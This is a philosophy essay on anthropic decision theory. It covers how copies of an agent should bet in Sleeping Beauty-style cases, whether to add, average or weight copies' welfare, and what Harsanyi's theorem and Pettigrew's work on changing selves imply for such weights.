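Armstrong names the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, with equal probability for each, and on tails both exist. A *physically selfish* Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so she is indifferent to a world in which only Snow White exists. A *psychologically selfish* Sleeping Beauty also ignores Snow White on tails, but on heads she cares about whichever of them exists, because that copy has a mind identical to hers. The table gives Armstrong's utilities for buying the coupon,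 from Sleeping Beauty's point of view, and the expected utilities and prices that follow from them.

| World | Probability | Total | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected utility | | 1 − 3x/2 | ½ − x | ½ − 3x/4 | ½ − x |
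| Indifference price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Selfish copies have different preferences, so Sunday's Beauty cannot commit them to a plan. Armstrong relies instead on his principle about linked decisions, *irrelevant inside details*. The psychologically selfish agent has the same utility as the averaging agent in every world, so the two should decide alike. The physically selfish agent's expected utility is always half that of the agent who adds, and halving a utility function does not change which option ranks highest. A causal decision theorist who rejects the principle could accept the prices for the other agents but dispute those for the two selfish agents.

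The factor of a half affects the price once an agent has mixed motives. If Beauty gives equal weight to the total and average utilities in the table, her price is 60 pence. If she replaces the total with physically selfish utility, her price is about 57 pence, because the selfish utilities are smaller and so move the price less towards 2/3 of a pound.

In a note, Armstrong suggests another way to understand the psychologically selfish agent. He imagines a "Sleeping Anti-Beauty", whose two copies on tails each want the other to lose. If both buy, their gains cancel and only the loss on heads remains, so her expected utility is −x/2. The mean of this and the total agent's 1 − 3x/2 is ½ − x. A psychologically selfish copy therefore bets like someone who gives equal weight to wanting the other copy to gain and wanting it to lose.

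Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, since an agent who could change her definition of it would have a motive to do so. He would also rather infer who counts as the same person from what an agent cares about than the reverse. The amount a selfish copy should pay is undefined until she has a preference about the world in which only the other copy exists.

The same gap appears in the puzzle of the presumptuous philosopher, which Bostrom devised as an objection to the thirder position. Physicists do not yet know whether the universe has a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and a philosopher bets on the larger number at odds of a trillion trillion to one without waiting for the experiment. Armstrong considers the simple case in which the small universe has one such philosopher and the large one has a trillion trillion. If the philosopher wants the largest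 total for everyone, accepting those odds makes sense, because all his counterparts in the large universe win along with him. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds. That is true of a psychologically selfish philosopher, but by the reasoning in the table, a physically selfish one would bet like one who wants the largest total, since he probably does not exist in the small universe.

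### Is a selfish copy really averaging?

Armstrong did not always distinguish two kinds of selfishness. *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* describes only one kind of selfish agent, who pays 50 pence because each copy loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails, as the average does. Several readers disputed this.

A commenter called Manfred proposed a game for ten people in which a coin flip determines whether one or nine of them decide. If one decides, that person gets $100 for answering "yea" and $700 for "nay". If nine decide, each gets $1,000 for "yea" and $700 for "nay". A selfish player who picks a policy beforehand expects $455 from "yea" and $350 from "nay". Manfred thought that an average utilitarian would expect $550 from "yea" and $700 from "nay", and so would answer "nay". Armstrong replied that these were the figures for someone who counts each world's result once, however many people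 receive the money. When the payments are averaged over all ten players, the expected values are also $455 and $350. This reply works, but because the number of people is fixed at ten, a player who added up the payments would choose "yea" too.

Manfred then varied the incubator so that, if the coin falls tails, a second toss puts the two copies in separate worlds, with one person in each. Each copy would gain or lose what she did before, but an averaging agent would now pay up to 2/3. Armstrong answered that an averaging agent cares how many people share a world, and he tightened his principle to apply only when two situations have the same possible worlds with the same number of people in each. That saves the principle, but a selfish agent might see no reason to care how many other people share her world.

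Wei Dai's objection uses a case without duplicates. Someone pulls a hundred people off the street, tosses a coin, and tells 99 of them how it landed and the last one the opposite. Almost anyone would say that a selfish person who hears "heads" should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. Dai argued that Armstrong's selfish agent would average over the people who might be her, namely those who heard "heads". If the ticket costs x dollars, they gain 1 − x on average if the coin fell heads and lose x if it fell tails, so she would pay only 50 cents. An agent like this would change her odds only when evidence ruled out a possible world. In an infinite universe, where everything that can happen happens somewhere, she would never change them.

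Armstrong first replied that an average over all hundred people yields 99 cents. When Dai insisted on the smaller group, Armstrong tentatively answered that the agent must account for how much likelier people are to hear "heads" when the coin fell heads. Dai has a good case against the 2011 account, but neither of Armstrong's later definitions leads to the result Dai describes. All hundred people exist whichever way the coin lands, so each can care only about herself, and her chance of hearing "heads" is 99% if the coin fell heads and 1% if it fell tails. Dai also asked what happens once a selfish copy learns which room she is in, and Armstrong conceded that this changes her preferences as well as her information.

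Beluga's *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* argues that selfish copies in the incubator should pay up to 2/3. Beluga imagines a gnome sitting in each of the two cells before the coin falls. Each gnome adopts the selfish goal of any human who appears in its cell and advises them. A human is certain to appear there on tails but has only a 50% chance of appearing on heads, so a gnome who sees one should think tails twice as likely as heads and advise paying up to 67 pence. Because the gnome existed all along, it can revise its probabilities in the ordinary way, and Beluga sees no reason for the human to ignore its advice.

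The argument runs into trouble if the humans care about the total. After seeing a human, the gnome seems to have reason to recommend 80 pence, the price that comes from counting the second copy twice. A commenter on the post worked out why. That advice is right for a gnome that cares about the total only if a human turns up in its own cell. Before the toss, such a gnome expects

¼(0) + ¼(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 5x/4.

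But humans who care about total welfare also care about the loss to a lone human in the other cell, which this gnome ignores. Including that loss brings the price back to 2/3. According to the commenter, selfish humans need no such correction, because a selfish human has no stake in a world where she doesn't exist.

That last step assumes physical selfishness. A psychologically selfish human would care about the lone person in the other cell, and a gnome that shared her concern would advise paying no more than 50 pence. The gnome argument shows that 2/3 is a consistent price for a selfish copy, but it doesn't rule out others.

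### Paying for duplicates

Beauty's purchase does not change how many copies exist, so the coupon bet cannot show whether adding the copies' welfare is a sensible rule when an agent controls their number. Armstrong considers making, deleting and merging copies in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma II* (2011), which contains an argument for adding welfare and prompted a strong objection to it.

Armstrong assumes that an agent places no intrinsic value on having any particular number of copies, that she never wants a future copy to decide differently from how it will, that all copies make the same choices about purely personal matters, and that no copy has special status. Averaging then causes trouble when rewards are delayed. Suppose she can have one chocolate bar now, two in ten minutes or three in twenty, and that ten duplicates will exist between the tenth minute and the twentieth but get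 no chocolate. Two bars averaged over eleven copies is only 0.18 of a bar each, so she would rather have one bar now than two in ten minutes. If she adds the copies' utilities instead, the duplicates don't affect her choice. Armstrong concludes that copies' personal utilities must be added, though he says he finds averaging more intuitive.

The commenter who supplied these figures then considered the case where the duplicates do get chocolate. With ten duplicates, the option of two bars in ten minutes now yields 22 bars in total, against three for an agent who waits alone. An agent who adds up everyone's bars would give up as many as 18 to have the duplicates made, even though they will eat their chocolate and vanish. The commenter would rather have two bars than one bar plus a million copies who each eat a bar and then merge back into the original, and would reject any theory that recommended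 giving up chocolate to create such copies.

One reply, which the commenter also considered, is to use the total rule only when others have already decided how many copies there will be. This would keep the coupon's price at 2/3, but it doesn't tell an agent whether to duplicate herself. Another reply is to subtract a fixed amount c from each copy's payoff before adding, as critical-level theories do in population ethics. The coupon's price stays at 2/3 because buying it doesn't change the amount subtracted on heads or on tails. If c is at least as large as what each duplicate would receive, the agent gains nothing by making duplicates. But creating a copy with a pleasant life can then count as a loss.

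The commenter also suggested dividing by all the copies an agent will ever have, whether or not they exist at the moment. This handles both versions of the chocolate case. When the duplicates get nothing, the rule divides every option by eleven, and waiting is still best. When they get two bars each, the average is two, which is less than the three she could eat alone. But the price for the coupon would drop to 50 pence, because there are two copies on tails and one on heads.

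People may resist paying for duplicates partly because the duplicates all do the same thing. In the discussion of *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, Armstrong says that if a hundred copies of him had exactly the same nice experience, he would count it as one positive experience. Similarly, according to *Population ethics and the value of variety*, two happy years are better than one, but less clearly so if a drug erases the memory of each year, perhaps because people who forget an experience are liable to repeat it. The essay suggests that only some goods keep their value when repeated. A second ice cream is still worth having if one has forgotten the first, but seeing a great film again after amnesia is more doubtful, and it would be horrible for a musician to forget a song and then write it again.

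This is a reason to discount repeated experiences, but averaging also discounts experiences that differ. If ten copies had ten quite different pleasures, an averaging agent would still count each at a tenth. It is also unclear whether the discount for repetition should apply to people. A commenter on the essay imagines a choice between rescuing eleven identical people and ten different ones. The eleven could argue that they should be rescued because there is one more of them, and each would value her own life no less because others had lives like it.

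### One copy at 10 or two at 9

EDT offers an argument for averaging that does not depend on feelings about repetition. Suppose Alice can create either one copy with a welfare of 10 or two copies with a welfare of 9 each. An agent who adds welfare prefers two copies (18 against 10), while an agent who averages it prefers one (10 against 9). Alice knows that her creator faced the same kind of choice and reasons as she does, but she does not yet know her own welfare. If she creates one copy, that is evidence that her creator did the same and that her own welfare is 10. If she creates two, she should expect it to be 9. A selfish Alice who follows EDT therefore creates one, the same choice as an agent who averages.

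Alice has made the same choice as an averaging agent would, but without averaging anything. An EDT agent who wanted the largest total would treat the same evidence as news about everyone and create two copies. Alice and the averaging agent can also choose differently when the average includes other people. If ten strangers each have a welfare of 1, creating one copy at 10 brings the average to about 1.8, and creating two at 9 brings it to about 2.3. The averaging agent now prefers two copies, but Alice still prefers one because the strangers' welfare doesn't matter to her choice.

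Alice also assumes that she exists. Suppose Sleeping Beauty and Snow White are the only possible copies and Sleeping Beauty is physically selfish. She judges the options before anyone exists, and values her own non-existence at 0. If there will be one copy, she has a 50% chance of being it and having a welfare of 10, so this option is worth 5 to her. If there will be two, she is certain to exist with a welfare of 9, so she prefers two. The value she gave to non-existence did not matter in the coupon bet, but the commenter who analysed the gnomes points out that it does matter when a decision can affect whether one exists. Here, she would prefer one copy if she valued non-existence at more than 8.

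Averaging is undefined when there are no copies, as Armstrong admits in the discussion of *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*. It can also make an agent trade badly. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* applies Armstrong's averaging utility function to a trick in which a lottery player is copied many times if he wins, and the copies later merge. During the trick the player expects to have won, but afterwards he no longer does. Someone could exploit this reversal to take his money.

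The average rule's treatment of suffering is harder to accept. Suppose an agent has one copy, in agony at −100 welfare. She could lower that copy's welfare to −101 and create ten more copies at −99. An averaging agent should do this because the average would rise to about −99.2, though the total would fall to −1,091. The commenter on the chocolate case saw that averaging over all the copies one will ever have leads to the same problem, and proposed adding up suffering while averaging happiness. That proposal requires an agent to decide which lives are worse than nothing. A plain average does not, since moving the zero point shifts every average by the same amount.

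## Weighted sums when one copy counts for more

An agent who wants some copies to count for more than others can multiply each copy's payoff by a weight before adding. With n copies, her utility function is then

U = w1u1 + w2u2 + ... + wnun,

where u1 is the first copy's payoff, w1 is the weight the agent puts on it, and so on. Adding the payoffs without weights amounts to setting every weight to 1. A copy who cares only about herself sets her own weight to 1 and the rest to 0. Only the ratios between the weights affect an agent's choices.

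In the lever case, pulling is worth 6wA − 4wB, so the agent should pull if B's weight is less than 1.5 times A's. The table sets A's weight at 1 and includes an agent who considers only the worst-off copy for comparison.

| Rule | Value of pulling | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| B's weight is 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 | pull |
| B's weight is 1.5 | 6 − 6 = 0 | either |
| B's weight is 2 | 6 − 8 = −2 | leave it |
| Only the worst-off copy counts | −4 | leave it |

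The threshold of 1.5 is A's gain divided by B's loss. An agent who favours B by 40% will still pull, so she does not need exact weights to make this choice. If B stood to lose 5.9 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to about 1.02, and a slight preference for B would be enough to stop her from pulling.

### Looking only at the worst-off copy

The rule in the last row of the table is usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Under that rule, the agent would leave the lever alone even if A stood to gain 6,000. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain for A outweighs B's loss as long as A's weight is positive.

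The worst-off rule also requires knowing each copy's starting welfare. The table assumes that both copies start at the same level. If A starts at 10 and B at 100, pulling raises the worst-off copy from 10 to 16, so the agent should now pull. A weighted sum gives the same answer whatever the starting levels, because they contribute the same amount to both options.

Suppose now that a fair coin will settle which copy gains 6 and which loses 4. Each copy expects to gain 1, so both would welcome the gamble. An agent who cares only about the worst-off copy turns it down, because someone will end up at −4 however the coin lands. She could apply her rule to the copies' expected payoffs instead, and then she would accept. But as soon as the coin landed, either way, she would want to call the whole thing off. An agent with a weighted sum values the gamble at

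½(6wA − 4wB) + ½(6wB − 4wA) = wA + wB,

which is positive for any weights that are not negative or both zero.

But some appeals to consistency favour a rule other than a sum. In *A Story of Consistency* (2023), two colleagues are choosing where to work in Oxford, and their preferences depend on the weather. If they agree on the laboratory both in sun and in rain, they should also choose it for any probability of rain. A second condition says they should also choose it if they are pessimists who judge each place by its worst case. The paper treats conditions like the first as a foundation for Bentham's sum, and conditions like the second as a foundation for Rawls's rule.

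### Credence and weight in a single choice

An agent can reach the lever's threshold without weighing one copy against the other. Let a be A's share of the total weight, so that B's share is 1 − a. Pulling is then worth

6a − 4(1 − a) = 10a − 4,

and the agent should pull when a is more than 0.4. Now take a selfish copy who does not know which copy she is and has credence p in being A. She expects 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4 from pulling, so she should pull when p is more than 0.4. The two calculations are the same except for the letter.

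An agent can also combine credence with a weight on each copy's welfare. A copy might think that she is as likely to be A as B, but that her welfare would matter 1.5 times as much if she were B. Her expected value for pulling the lever is then ½(6) − ½(1.5 × 4) = 0. A copy with a credence of 0.4 in being A who gives both copies' welfare equal weight also gets 0, and so does one with a credence of 0.75 who thinks her welfare would matter 4.5 times as much if she were B. All three are indifferent to pulling the lever, and they would make the same choice as each other if the payoffs changed slightly. An observer of their choices can therefore work out only the ratio between the two copies' products of credence and weight.

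In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) considers cases in which an observer knows everything about the world except which of several identical observers she is. She argues that if these observers all bet the same way and aim to maximise a weighted sum of their winnings, with weight ci on observer i, they will bet as if each had credence ci/Σci in being observer i. Once they have settled the weights, they don't need to find out anything else to decide how to bet.

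In one of Adlam's examples, adapted from the philosopher David Albert, five copies of a woman spend a year in induced comas. Researchers randomly assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and feed each copy in proportion to her number. When she wakes, each copy bets on which number she received before she can tell how heavy she is. If the copies want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. But they might care more about the heavier copies, perhaps on the principle that more is better. If their masses are proportional to their numbers, the copy assigned 10 has 10/18 of the total weight and the two assigned 1 have 2/18 between them, so they should all bet on 10.

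Few people would weight their copies by mass, but Adlam's other example has a more natural motive. Some physical theories imply that random fluctuations produce huge numbers of "Boltzmann brains", which briefly have the same experiences as an ordinary person and then fall apart. Someone who is offered a bet that she is not a Boltzmann brain could reasonably ignore the brains' losses, since the brains would not last long enough to notice them. She would then bet as if she were certain of being an ordinary person, even if almost all the observers with her experiences were Boltzmann brains.

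Negative weights can lead an agent to accept a bet that harms both copies. With a weight of 2 on A and −1 on B, an agent would accept a bet on which A loses 1 and B loses 3, because the weighted sum is −2 + 3 = 1. Adlam allows that this may be a reason to rule out negative weights. She thinks all other weights are permissible, and quotes the philosopher Huw Price's remark that rationality does not dictate "preference itself".

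Ordinary bets can have a similar problem. If a man values money more on rainy days, his bets on the weather will reflect both his credence in rain and this preference. But rainfall records could help show whether his credence was good. Adlam argues that nothing comparable can be done for A and B. If we name a copy, we have already said which one she is, and if we follow only "me", there is one result and no series of trials to count.

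Adlam concludes that no way of assigning these credences is rationally compelling. The betting argument by itself supports only the weaker claim that practical success cannot show one assignment to be better than another. Elga defended equal credences as a principle about what to believe, whatever one's aims, so Adlam needs separate arguments against that principle.

### Weights in the Sleeping Beauty bet

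Armstrong's coupon pays £1 on tails and costs x at each waking. Armstrong gives no prices for copies with unequal weights, so the ones that follow are worked out here from his set-up. Let H be the weight on the copy who wakes if the coin falls heads, and let T be the combined weight of the Monday and Tuesday copies if it falls tails. A plan to buy is worth

½H(−x) + ½T(1 − x),

which is zero when

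x = T/(H + T).

| Heads copy | Monday copy on tails | Tuesday copy on tails | Indifference price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 1/2 |

A Beauty who counts Tuesday's copy half as much as Monday's will pay up to 60 pence for the coupon. So will a Beauty who counts both tails copies fully but gives equal weight to total and average welfare, and one who considers only the coupon in front of her and has a credence of 0.6 in tails. We therefore cannot tell from the price alone which of these three ways a Beauty is reasoning.

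In the last two rows of the table, the weights add up to 1 however the coin lands. Such weights always lead to a price of 50 pence, because both tails copies gain the same 1 − x and it makes no difference how Beauty divides her concern between them. To see the division matter, change the coupon so that it pays £2 if she buys it on Tuesday. It still pays £1 on Monday if the coin fell tails, and Beauty still cannot tell the days apart. If Monday's copy has a share m of the weight on tails, buying is worth

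½(−x) + ½[m(1 − x) + (1 − m)(2 − x)] = ½(2 − m) − x,

so the indifference price is 1 − m/2. Beauty should now pay 75 pence if she weighs the days equally, 55 pence if Monday has nine-tenths of the weight, and 95 pence if Tuesday does.

When the number of copies can vary, an agent who uses weights must therefore decide how much each copy counts relative to the others in the same world, and whether a world with more copies has more total weight.

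### Harsanyi's theorem

A weighted sum is easy to calculate, but an agent could combine payoffs in many other ways. The best-known argument for the weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 about how to evaluate options that affect several people. It has three premises. The first is that each person's good satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so the expected value of a utility function can represent how good a gamble is for her. The second is that the moral value of a gamble satisfies the same axioms. The third is that if a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this third premise the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it concerns people's prospects before the uncertainty is resolved. Together, the premises imply that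 moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this for two people and a set of fruits. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Ann's utility for an apple is a, meaning that an apple is exactly as good for her as a gamble with probability a of a banana and otherwise a coconut. Bob's utility for a strawberry, s, is defined in the same way.

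There is also a moral scale, on which two bananas are worth 1 and two coconuts are worth 0. A banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob is worth some amount w, and a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob is worth v. Let x be the moral value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. To find it, compare two gambles on a fair coin:

- on heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts;
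- on heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, and on tails Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. The gambles are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. When the two win or lose together, the gamble is worth x/2. When only one of them can win, it is worth half the value of each result. An apple for Ann with a coconut for Bob is worth aw, since Bob is unaffected and an apple is as good for Ann as a chance a of a banana. A strawberry for Bob with a coconut for Ann is worth sv. Therefore x/2 = aw/2 + sv/2, and

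x = aw + sv.

The same comparison works for the lever. Equal chances of the payoffs (6, −4) and (0, 0) give A and B the same prospects as equal chances of (6, 0) and (0, −4). If we set U(0, 0) to zero, then U(6, −4) = U(6, 0) + U(0, −4). So the value of pulling the lever is the value of A's gain alone plus the value of B's loss alone.

Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), and later writers supplied several other proofs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi assumed, without stating it until 1992, that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. They think the assumption is harmless because an ethical theory can consider merely possible situations.

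The assumption affects how far the theorem determines the weights. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) state that the weights are unique when, roughly, no individual's utility is a fixed combination of the others' utilities. If two copies always receive the same payoff, this condition fails and the theorem determines only the sum of their weights, which is why H and T were enough to price the original coupon.

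### Is utility the same as welfare?

The theorem is about utilities that describe how good gambles are for each person. The payoffs in the lever case are amounts of welfare, which may differ from those utilities. The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection to Harsanyi, who had hoped to show that the good is the sum of welfare.

Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of her welfare, as it might be if a sure 5 units were better for her than an even chance of 10 or nothing. If A and B both start with 10 units, pulling the lever changes the sum of their utilities from 2√10 ≈ 6.32 to √16 + √6 ≈ 6.45, and the agent should pull. If both start with 5 units, it changes the sum from 2√5 ≈ 4.47 to √11 + √1 ≈ 4.32, and she should not. She weighs A and B equally in both cases, so a refusal to pull does not prove that she favours B. She may be giving priority to whichever copy would be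 worse off.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem does not by itself establish a sum of welfare, but they think it shows an important link between risk and inequality. An agent who is neutral about risks to one person's welfare must add up welfare across people. If she thinks caution is better for that person, she must also give priority to people who are worse off.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen differently. They start with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume that her ranking can be extended to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. They prove, under some technical conditions, that the welfare numbers she adds must also be utilities of the kind Harsanyi used. Any other observer who accepts his premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of those numbers. They acknowledge that this other observer's weights may be unequal,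 which they consider a weakness from a utilitarian's point of view.

### Why the theorem leaves the weights open

In the proof, Ann's weight is w, the moral value of giving her a banana while Bob gets a coconut. No premise requires w to equal Bob's weight, v. An observer who cares ten times as much about Ann as about Bob can satisfy every axiom, and so can one who favours Bob. The Pareto principle requires only that both weights be positive.

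Equal weights have no clear meaning without a way to compare one person's utility with another's, because doubling the numbers on Ann's scale and halving her weight doesn't change any choice. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about Zhou's version of the theorem, which could not guarantee equal weights without giving the size of the utility numbers a meaning of its own. This is less of a problem for copies, because it is natural to measure A's and B's welfare in the same units when they wake, which makes the claim that B counts double a substantive one.

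Equal weights require a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. In the lever case, this principle implies that a gain of 6 for A is as good as a gain of 6 for B, so 6wA = 6wB and the weights are equal.

In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) prove that a single ranking of individual prospects determines the ranking for the whole group. Their theorem assumes anonymity, which prevents names from mattering, and two other conditions, but it does not assume expected utility theory. If the individual ranking does satisfy expected utility theory, the group's ranking must be by expected total utility, with everyone counting equally.

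### From Ann and Bob to A and B

We can apply Harsanyi's theorem to copies by replacing Ann and Bob with copies A and B, and the moral observer with the agent who went to sleep. The Pareto principle then requires her to prefer a gamble that is better for one copy and at least as good for the other. This requirement is plausible if she cares only about her copies' welfare, but if she is devoted to paperclips, she can reject it without inconsistency.

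Impartiality is harder to apply to an agent's copies. Most people think that a moral judge should not favour Ann merely because she is Ann. But an agent planning for her own copies may not be trying to judge impartially, and the other premises do not require her to. So she has an argument for using a weighted sum, but not yet for making the weights equal.

The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that it can fail if people's preferences rest on different subjective probabilities. An agent who plans before the duplication meets this assumption, since she has only one set of credences about the world. If the copies later learn different things, the theorem does not guarantee that a single weighted sum will respect the preferences of both. When the theorem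 applies, the weights are the same in every state of the world and under every policy, so an agent cannot count B double in some states and half in others.

A further difficulty is that Harsanyi's theorem is about a fixed group, whereas in the Sleeping Beauty case there is no Tuesday copy if the coin falls heads. McCarthy and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of varying size by treating non-existence as a possible outcome for an individual. Different ways of comparing existence with non-existence then lead to different rules, including critical-level rules and several versions of averaging. So the case for a weighted sum is strongest when the number of copies is fixed, as in the lever case.

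Another of Harsanyi's arguments is even closer to a copy's situation. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, along with that person's tastes, and proposed that one option is morally better than another if the observer would prefer it. If Elga is right about their credences, A and B are really in this position when they wake. But the observer counts everyone equally only because Harsanyi gave her an equal chance of being each person. If he had given her a two-thirds chance of being Bob, she would have chosen as though Bob counted double.

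### Pettigrew on past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew defends a weighted sum for a more everyday problem, in which a person's values can change, sometimes because of the choice she is making. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of Aneri, who must decide whether to become a police officer or a conservation officer. Given her current values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. If she joined the police, however, she would probably come to value conformity more and would then be content with the job.

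Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group, on whose behalf her present self decides. She uses her present credences, but for utilities she takes a weighted average over all her selves. The value of an act a is

V(a) = Σs P(s given a) Σi αs,i Us,i(a),

where s is a possible state of the world, Us,i is the utility function that self i has in that state, and the weights αs,i add up to 1 within each state.

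Suppose, using invented numbers, that Aneri's present and future selves would both give conservation work a 7, while her present self gives police work a 3 and the self it would produce gives it an 8. If the future self has weight f, police work is worth 3(1 − f) + 8f = 3 + 5f, so she should join the police only if f is more than 0.8.

Pettigrew averages the utilities of an agent's selves but not their credences. He argues that selves with different credences share the aim of getting at the truth, so they cannot complain if the present self uses her own credences, provided she has taken their evidence into account. Their values have no such shared aim, so they can complain if she uses only her own utilities.

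### Staying close to everyone's utilities

Pettigrew's argument for weighted averages starts from what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation, under which a compromise between people who disagree should be no further from each person's attitudes than necessary. He illustrates this with three friends choosing between the cinema and darts.

| | Cinema | Darts |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 3 | 6 |
| Pepijn | 8 | 9 |
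| Quentin | 6 | 3 |
| Proposed compromise | 6 | 1 |
| Better compromise | 6 | 4 |

If we plot each row as a point on a graph, the three friends' points form a triangle, and their weighted averages are exactly the points inside it or on its edges. The compromise at (6, 1) lies outside the triangle, and (6, 4) is closer to all three friends. Pettigrew shows that for any compromise that is not a weighted average, some other compromise is closer to everyone, while moving from a weighted average to any other compromise takes us further from at least one person.

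The proof relies on measuring distance in a straight line. Pettigrew derives this measure from five conditions, one of which is that swapping two utilities, and so reversing their order, should increase the distance. A reader who doubts one of the conditions can doubt the result. Pettigrew also grants that rival methods of combining attitudes have attractive features that his lacks, and that no method has them all.

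The worst-off rule fails his test. It assigns 3 to both the cinema and darts, the lowest utility for each, but the point (4.5, 4.5) is closer to every friend. The plain sum, at (17, 18), also fails. That failure matters only if the number of selves can vary, because a sum and an equal average rank the options alike for a group of fixed size. Pettigrew's weights add up to 1 in every state, so if each of Beauty's wakings counts as a self that cares only about its own winnings, she will pay at most 50 pence for the coupon.

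The argument also applies less directly to copies than to selves with different values. One can try to stay close to the opinions Omar, Pepijn and Quentin have about the cinema, but a payoff of −4 is not an opinion. If A and B both want the largest total for the two of them, their utility functions are identical, so every weighted average of the two is the same function. The weights matter only if the copies disagree, for instance because each wants the best for herself. Then the average is 6a − 4(1 − a), as before.

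### How Pettigrew sets the weights

Pettigrew finds few rational limits on the weights, and those he does find seem to him more moral than rational. He does not think a rational person must weigh all her selves equally, because this requirement could alienate her from her own decisions: she might have to act on values she no longer holds or does not yet hold. He does not say equal weights would be irrational, only that she may take alienation into account when choosing the weights.

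Most of the considerations Pettigrew offers concern how closely one self is connected to another. He borrows this idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that shared memories, beliefs and other psychological links are often more important than strict identity. Pettigrew would give more weight to selves who share more of the present self's memories, beliefs or values. He also thinks that a past self may earn some weight by making sacrifices that benefit the present self.

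This last suggestion goes against a common view that abandoned desires should count for nothing. Pettigrew's example is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to study physics. He compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother made sacrifices for her education and hoped that she would go to university. Roshni may reasonably let her grandmother's wishes tip the balance, and he thinks Blandine may do the same with the wishes of her former self. Blandine abandoned her wish, however, whereas Roshni's grandmother kept hers until she died. Pettigrew replies that if a person is a group of selves, Blandine's earlier selves never gave up their wish either, because they still had it when they ceased to exist.

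These considerations apply equally to A and B on the morning they wake. Both have all the original's memories and values, and they benefit equally from whatever she gave up. The considerations could support unequal weights if one copy lost part of her memory or the two had spent years apart. Pettigrew offers these considerations as things for an agent to reflect on, so even then two reasonable agents could settle on different weights for the same pair.

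### Fair chances

Suppose the researchers can give one copy a pleasant day worth 10 units, and the agent, who weighs A and B equally, can choose A, choose B or toss a coin. All three options have an expected value of 10, so a weighted sum gives her no reason to prefer the coin, though many people would think tossing it fairer. The result looks worse if B's weight is 1.01 and A's is 1. Choosing B is then worth 10.1 and tossing the coin 10.05, so B would get the day every time, even if the agent faced the same choice a hundred times.

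Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that the axioms of expected utility theory are questionable for a social observer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk identify Independence as the main axiom in dispute. It states that if one prospect is better than another, mixing each with the same chance of a third does not reverse the order. An agent who satisfies the axioms and thinks it equally good for A or B to have the day must also think a coin toss between them is equally good. Someone who prefers the toss to either certain option must give up expected utility theory, at least in this form. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) places Diamond's objection in a long debate about Harsanyi's theorem and fair distribution.

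Equality in the final result is a separate concern, and it can conflict with the Pareto principle instead. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, a gamble in which Ann and Bob win or lose together is exactly as good as one in which only one of them can win. Someone who dislikes inequality might prefer the first gamble, even though it gives neither of them better prospects. Fleurbaey raised doubts about the Pareto principle under risk in 2010, and some philosophers accept it only for outcomes that are certain.

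A defender of the weighted sum can reply that unfair treatment belongs in the payoffs. If B is worse off for never having had a chance, the agent should subtract something from B's payoff when she gives the day to A without a toss. She may then prefer to toss the coin without violating any axiom. But the proof requires combining outcomes freely, and including unfairness in the payoffs makes this harder, because "A gets the day after a fair toss" cannot occur if nobody tosses a coin. The reply also does not help if B never finds out and feels no worse, unless unfairness can be bad for someone who does not notice it.

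If the agent prefers tossing a coin to giving A the day, it may also seem that she should want to toss again when the coin comes up for A. To avoid tossing forever, she has to treat the earlier toss as relevant. It seems reasonable to say that B has already had a fair chance, but she is then judging outcomes partly by how they came about, as the defender of expected utility also proposed.

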